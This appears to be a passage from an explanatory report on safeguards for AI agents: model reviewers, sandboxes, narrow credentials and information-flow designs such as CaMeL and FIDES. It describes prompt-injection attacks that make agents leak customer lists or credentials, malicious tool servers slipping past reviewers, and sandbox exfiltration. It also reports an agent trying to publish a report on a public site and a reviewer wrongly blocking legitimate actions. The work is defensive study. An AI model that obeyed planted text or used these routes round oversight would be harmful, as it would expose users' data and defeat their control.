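OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job because a sandbox handles most actions first. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review all 720 actions.

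Codex's reviewer also works with more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI, it receives the relevant tool responses and the agent's visible messages but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself without changing anything. It can therefore check where a job number came from, but text an attacker planted in a tool response can reach it too.

Calls to MCP tools go to the reviewer only if the tool's annotations or the user's settings require approval. Servers write their own annotations, so a malicious server might keep a dangerous tool's calls from reaching the reviewer, unless the user has chosen a stricter setting.

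In OpenAI's own tests, published in April, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests in a sample of internal use. It refused 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. The 99.3% covers attacks that ran outside code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The figure fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that deleted or altered data. They say the reviewer mostly allowed these attacks because it judged the harm not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with that judgment.

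Codex's reviewer did worse in Trajectory Labs' evaluation, stopping only about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The reviewer had changed by then and the attacks ran through a web browser, so the two results don't contradict each other. It is also unclear whether the reviewer misjudged the remaining attacks or never received them.

Codex's tolerance for minor harm also shows up in AmPermBench. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 76 of the 84 overreaching actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. For nearly all of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the action was small, limited in scope or reversible. OpenAI designed the reviewer to stop serious or irreversible harm, so the approvals are partly due to policy. But a user who had just told the agent which files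 it could delete would probably regard them as mistakes.

A stronger model may not fix this. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user wanted. But when Yang and colleagues gave the Codex reviewer a stronger OpenAI model, its misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. Giving Claude Code's reviewer a stronger model cut its misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the new model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. The reviewer also mistakenly blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in the prompt-injection cases, up from 23.

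### Can an attacker fool the reviewer?

Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 21 agent products, object that using one model to guard another is circular, because if planted text can manipulate the agent, similar text may manipulate the reviewer. They accept that restricting what the reviewer reads could help, but cite research in which judge models lost accuracy on material unlike their training data. That research studied models trained for judging, while auto mode uses a general-purpose model with written instructions, so the finding may not apply to it.

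Restricting the reviewer's input answers the most direct form of the objection, because an attacker can't argue with a reviewer that never reads the attacker's text. Anthropic adds that the layers reinforce each other, since a successful attack has to get past the probe, hijack the agent, and then produce an action that the reviewer accepts. But multiplying the three layers' failure rates as if they were independent would be a mistake, because an attacker can keep adjusting one attack until it passes them all.

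The attacker can also look for harmful actions that the reviewer misjudges. Apollo's attacks still got through 7% of the time after Anthropic strengthened auto mode. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Codex's reviewer, which does read tool responses. Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to treat the reviewer as a guarantee. Rehberger's August 2026 attack on auto mode, which Willison reported, also succeeded, though apparently in small samples.

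Successful attacks on model reviewers don't settle whether a model or a person is safer, because attackers can fool people too, and a person may approve actions without reading them. A model does carry a different kind of risk, since an attacker can practise against one that protects every customer but can't rehearse in the same way on the furniture shop's manager. However, a company can correct a model's mistake for all its customers with one update, whereas training thousands of people to read prompts more carefully is slow and the effects may not last.

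### What each reviewer is better placed to judge

A model is the better choice for dangers that are visible in a call. It can read a long command in full and apply the same rules to the hundredth action as to the first, while Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The attacker's email in the furniture shop should be similarly easy to recognise, because it would send a customer list to an address the manager never mentioned.

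A person is a better source than a model for anything the request leaves out. The manager knows which supplier is in a dispute with the shop, which files belong to a colleague, and whether she meant this month's orders or all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that no model, however capable, can supply such facts, because only the user knows them.

But a person who knows a rule may still miss an agent breaking it. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, even with the restriction and its consequences on the screen. Nobody has tested people on AmPermBench, so we don't know how much of the overreach they would have caught.

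Agents and reviewers did well once the limits were explicit, so the manager's knowledge may be more useful before the agent starts than at an approval prompt. Few people will write a complete list of limits in advance, and most participants in Yan's study put off the decision by choosing "ask". Yang and colleagues suggest that a system should ask the user when the limits of a request are uncertain. They did not measure how often it would have to ask, and frequent questions could bring back approval fatigue.

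## What limits the damage when a gate lets a harmful action through?

Even a good gate misses some harmful actions, and the risk grows as an agent meets more attacks. Suppose a malicious response makes the agent propose a harmful action with probability $h$, and the gate catches a share $c$ of those actions. One exposure then does harm with probability $h(1-c)$, and over $n$ independent exposures the chance of at least one success is

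$$1-\bigl(1-h(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

The table uses $h = 0.19$, roughly the success rate of Trajectory Labs' attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer. The two catch rates come from Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

| Gate | Catch rate | Risk, 1 exposure | Risk, 10 exposures | Risk, 100 exposures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 13.6% | 16% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| Model reviewer | 89% | 2% | 19% | 88% |

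These figures are only an illustration, because the inputs come from different studies with different agents and different harmful actions. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Repeats of one attack tend to end the same way, which would lower the risk, but an attacker who improves the attack after each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

At this value of $h$, a gate would have to catch about 99.95% of harmful actions to keep the risk over 100 exposures below 1%. A more resistant agent also lowers the risk. At the Claude models' average attack success rate of 0.09% in the same evaluation, 100 exposures would carry a risk of about 9% without a gate, though attackers who adapt have achieved success rates far above 0.09%.

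A stricter gate also stops more harmless actions, which are most of what an agent proposes. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the gate wrongly stops 0.4% of the others, the rate Anthropic measured for auto mode on its own staff's tool calls. The gate then stops about 40 harmless actions for each harmful one the agent proposes. If it catches 89% of harmful actions, only about one refusal in 46 is correct. In auto mode, the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken refusal. If the host sent those refusals to a person instead, she would soon learn that approving them is nearly always right.

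The formula leaves out how much harm a successful attack does. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this the "blast radius" and argues that developers should limit it before they try to steer the model's behaviour. An agent with no access to the customer list can't leak it, no matter how many times the agent is exposed to an attack or what a person approves.

### Narrow credentials

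An agent that can only read a database can't delete its records, and one that never holds a password can't send it to an attacker. In Claude Cowork, the user's credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give programs access to something) stay in the computer's own password store. The isolated environment where the agent's code runs gets a token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session, and the user can revoke it separately.

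In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so even a good reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and network connections available to the agent would have worked.

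### Sandboxes

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. On the user's machine, it can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder.

A sandbox can still leak data through the connections it allows. Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed those connections. An outside researcher found that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic now rejects any such request that doesn't carry the session's own token. Email has the same weakness. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a sandbox that permits email will also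 permit a plausible message containing private data.

Cowork's virtual machine also doesn't restrict tool servers that run on the user's computer. Anthropic moved them outside the virtual machine because some need to work with other local programs, and now treats them like any software a user might install.

Sandboxes can also get in the way of ordinary work. In 41 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was poorly suited to the task. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate tests and builds, and the product then offered to rerun the command without protection. Repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

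### Reversible actions

If an action can be undone, a mistake at the gate need not cause permanent harm. In the reports of harm that Zhong and colleagues examined, 40% of cases with a known outcome involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

The YoloFS system holds changes back for the user's review. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can return to an earlier state without losing the rest of the session's work.

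Leaks are harder to reverse. A host could delay outgoing emails for a few minutes, but someone would still have to notice the harmful one before it was sent.

### Separating planning from reading

Another approach keeps planted text away from the model that chooses the actions. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between two models, and in 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

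1. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a complete plan as a short program. It never reads untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary.
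4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks those records and allows or denies the call.

In the furniture shop, the plan would be to fetch the tickets, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the manager the summary. The planted instruction would reach only the quarantined model. It couldn't add an email to the plan, because the privileged model would have finished the plan before the quarantined model read the ticket.

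Separation alone doesn't protect the values inside a plan. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a plan that reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him a message. Someone who can write in the channel might supply a different address, and the message would go to the wrong person even though every step was the one the user wanted. CaMeL records that the address came from untrusted text, so a policy can block its use as a recipient.

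The CaMeL defence stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat environments. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss in task performance from defences of this kind at up to 30%.

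The performance loss is probably larger when an agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner had to write branches in advance for every situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and false information on the screen could still steer it into the wrong branch.

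CaMeL also checks its policies only as each tool call comes up, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The extension finds the path through the plan that lacks an approval and returns it to the planner for correction. It may reject some safe plans, because it considers paths through a loop that the plan would never take in practice.

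### An example with labels

CaMeL's records are a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and blocks flows that a policy forbids. The Cumulative Consent Ledger's monitor traces files in a similar way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes instead of fixing every step in advance.

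Costa and colleagues use the example of an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to someone. The same steps apply in the furniture shop. Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarise three tickets, one of which the attacker wrote, and email the summary to an outside workshop that repairs the shop's chairs.

Each piece of data has two labels. The first marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the second lists who may read it. If the agent combines $x$ and $y$, the result is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

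$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y.$$

| Data | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Yes | Anyone |
| First customer's ticket | No | Staff, first customer |
| Second customer's ticket | No | Staff, second customer |
| Attacker's ticket | No | Staff, attacker |
| Summary of all three | No | Staff |

A trusted-action rule allows an action such as issuing a refund only if the agent chose it while its context contained only trusted data. A call that sends data out must satisfy either that rule or a permitted-flow rule, which requires that every recipient be allowed to read the data.

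An ordinary agent with these rules added reads the tickets, so its context becomes untrusted, and the planted instruction leads it to propose emailing the customer list to the attacker. That call fails both rules, because the context is untrusted and only staff may read the list. But the email the manager legitimately requested also fails, because the agent has read the tickets and the workshop isn't a permitted reader of the summary. The host has to block that email or ask her to approve it.

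FIDES avoids this by hiding the untrusted text from the planning model:

1. The host fetches the tickets and stores their text in variables. The planner sees only the variables' names, so its context stays trusted.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the variables. The host stores the summary in a new variable, which it labels untrusted and readable only by staff.
3. The planner proposes emailing the contents of that variable to the workshop. It chose the action and the recipient from the manager's request alone, so the call passes the trusted-action rule and the host sends the email.

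The planted instruction can still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty. A stricter rule could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of customers' tickets.

Some tasks require the planner to learn what the text contains. If the manager wants the agent to book a repair visit whenever a ticket asks for one, the planner can have the quarantined model answer only yes or no. The attacker may be able to change the answer, but can't use it to give the planner a new instruction. A policy could reasonably allow that much influence over a repair booking, though perhaps not over a payment.

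### Measured protection and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. Hiding text therefore removed most of the successful attacks, but the planner could still choose to open a variable and read the attacker's words, so the rules were needed to stop the rest.

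That perfect result depends on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they labeled the fields knowing where the attacks would be. A company would have to work out for itself which fields to mark as untrusted, and an attack through a field it wrongly marked as trusted could succeed.

The protection also made the agent less useful. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed when nobody was attacking.

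| Environment | Ordinary agent | FIDES, rules off | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office | 75.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

Much of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and better models reduce it. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Other failures were by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted.

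### Fewer requests for approval

Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair, because a company would require a person to approve every action with consequences that an unprotected agent wanted to take. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed as well as how many tasks it completed.

The PRUDENTIA agent adds three things to FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and rules that apply, so the planner can look for a route that breaks none of them. It requires the planner to explain why it needs to read hidden text before opening it. It also lets the planner ask the user to endorse a piece of text, and the endorsement changes the text's label to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

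The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The number of approvals is the total across all the tasks an agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
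| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every 11 tasks it completed, while the ordinary agent needed about three for every four. PRUDENTIA also completed slightly more tasks. But its advantage depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 approvals, compared with 7.8 for FIDES, and completed fewer tasks without help.

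On WASP, a benchmark of agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack diverted it from its task. The attacks diverted an ordinary agent 15% to 61% of the time, depending on the model and website. However, the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so PRUDENTIA never had to read the untrusted text to choose its next action.

The AgentDojo test didn't involve real people. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed when there was no attack and assumed the user would grant them. Their claim that no attack succeeds also assumes that the user would reject any harmful action the rules sent for approval, but people in other experiments often failed to do this. An endorsement can also affect later actions. If the manager endorses the attacker's ticket without reading it closely, the planted instruction becomes trusted, and those actions can go ahead without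 another prompt.

The planning also makes PRUDENTIA more expensive. With GPT-4o, it cost about four to ten times as much per task as the ordinary agent with labels and rules, though still less than seven US cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce the cost.

### What the rules require and what they miss

Someone has to write the policies and label the data. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined low user effort, formally defined policies, and enforcement by fixed rules. Label-based systems often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools. CaMeL and FIDES build their policies into the system, so users can't easily change them if their needs differ from the designer's.

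Labelling is harder when servers come from many developers. MCP has no settled way for a server to mark part of a response as untrusted, so the host would have to treat the whole response as untrusted or apply separate rules for each tool. The first option is safer but would block more legitimate work.

Labels also miss information that an agent reveals through its choice of actions. Suppose the furniture shop's agent visits a supplier's website only when stock is low. The supplier can infer from a visit that stock is low, even though the agent never sends a stock figure. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

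FIDES and PRUDENTIA also depend on the tools themselves being trustworthy. Neither is designed to stop an instruction hidden in a tool's description, or a server whose own code steals data, as the altered Postmark server's did. Neither prevents ordinary mistakes, because an agent that misunderstands a trusted request can delete the wrong records without breaking any rule about information flow.

### The decisions left to people

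Limits set in advance can spare people decisions they aren't equipped to make. Anthropic argues that someone who doesn't write code shouldn't have to judge whether a complicated command is safe, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead of relying on users to read commands.

Information-flow rules go further by picking out the actions that need a decision. If the furniture shop's agent had to read the tickets in full before emailing the workshop, the manager would get one question. The host could show the reason for it, which is that the agent has read text from strangers and is now trying to send information to someone outside the shop. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users these labels and the origin of the data, since an attacker can't alter the labels. An attacker also can't use persuasive text to suppress the question, because a fixed rule triggers it.

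People could spend longer on each request if there were fewer of them. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, answering the ordinary agent's 52 requests through conventional prompts would take about 14 minutes, while answering PRUDENTIA's roughly seven through the more detailed ledger would take about four.

Nobody has tested whether people would use that time well. Most of the remaining requests would be harmless, as all of them were in Kolluri and colleagues' AgentDojo test, so users might keep approving them by habit. But the rules would still restrict the other actions, and narrow credentials would limit what a mistaken approval could expose.
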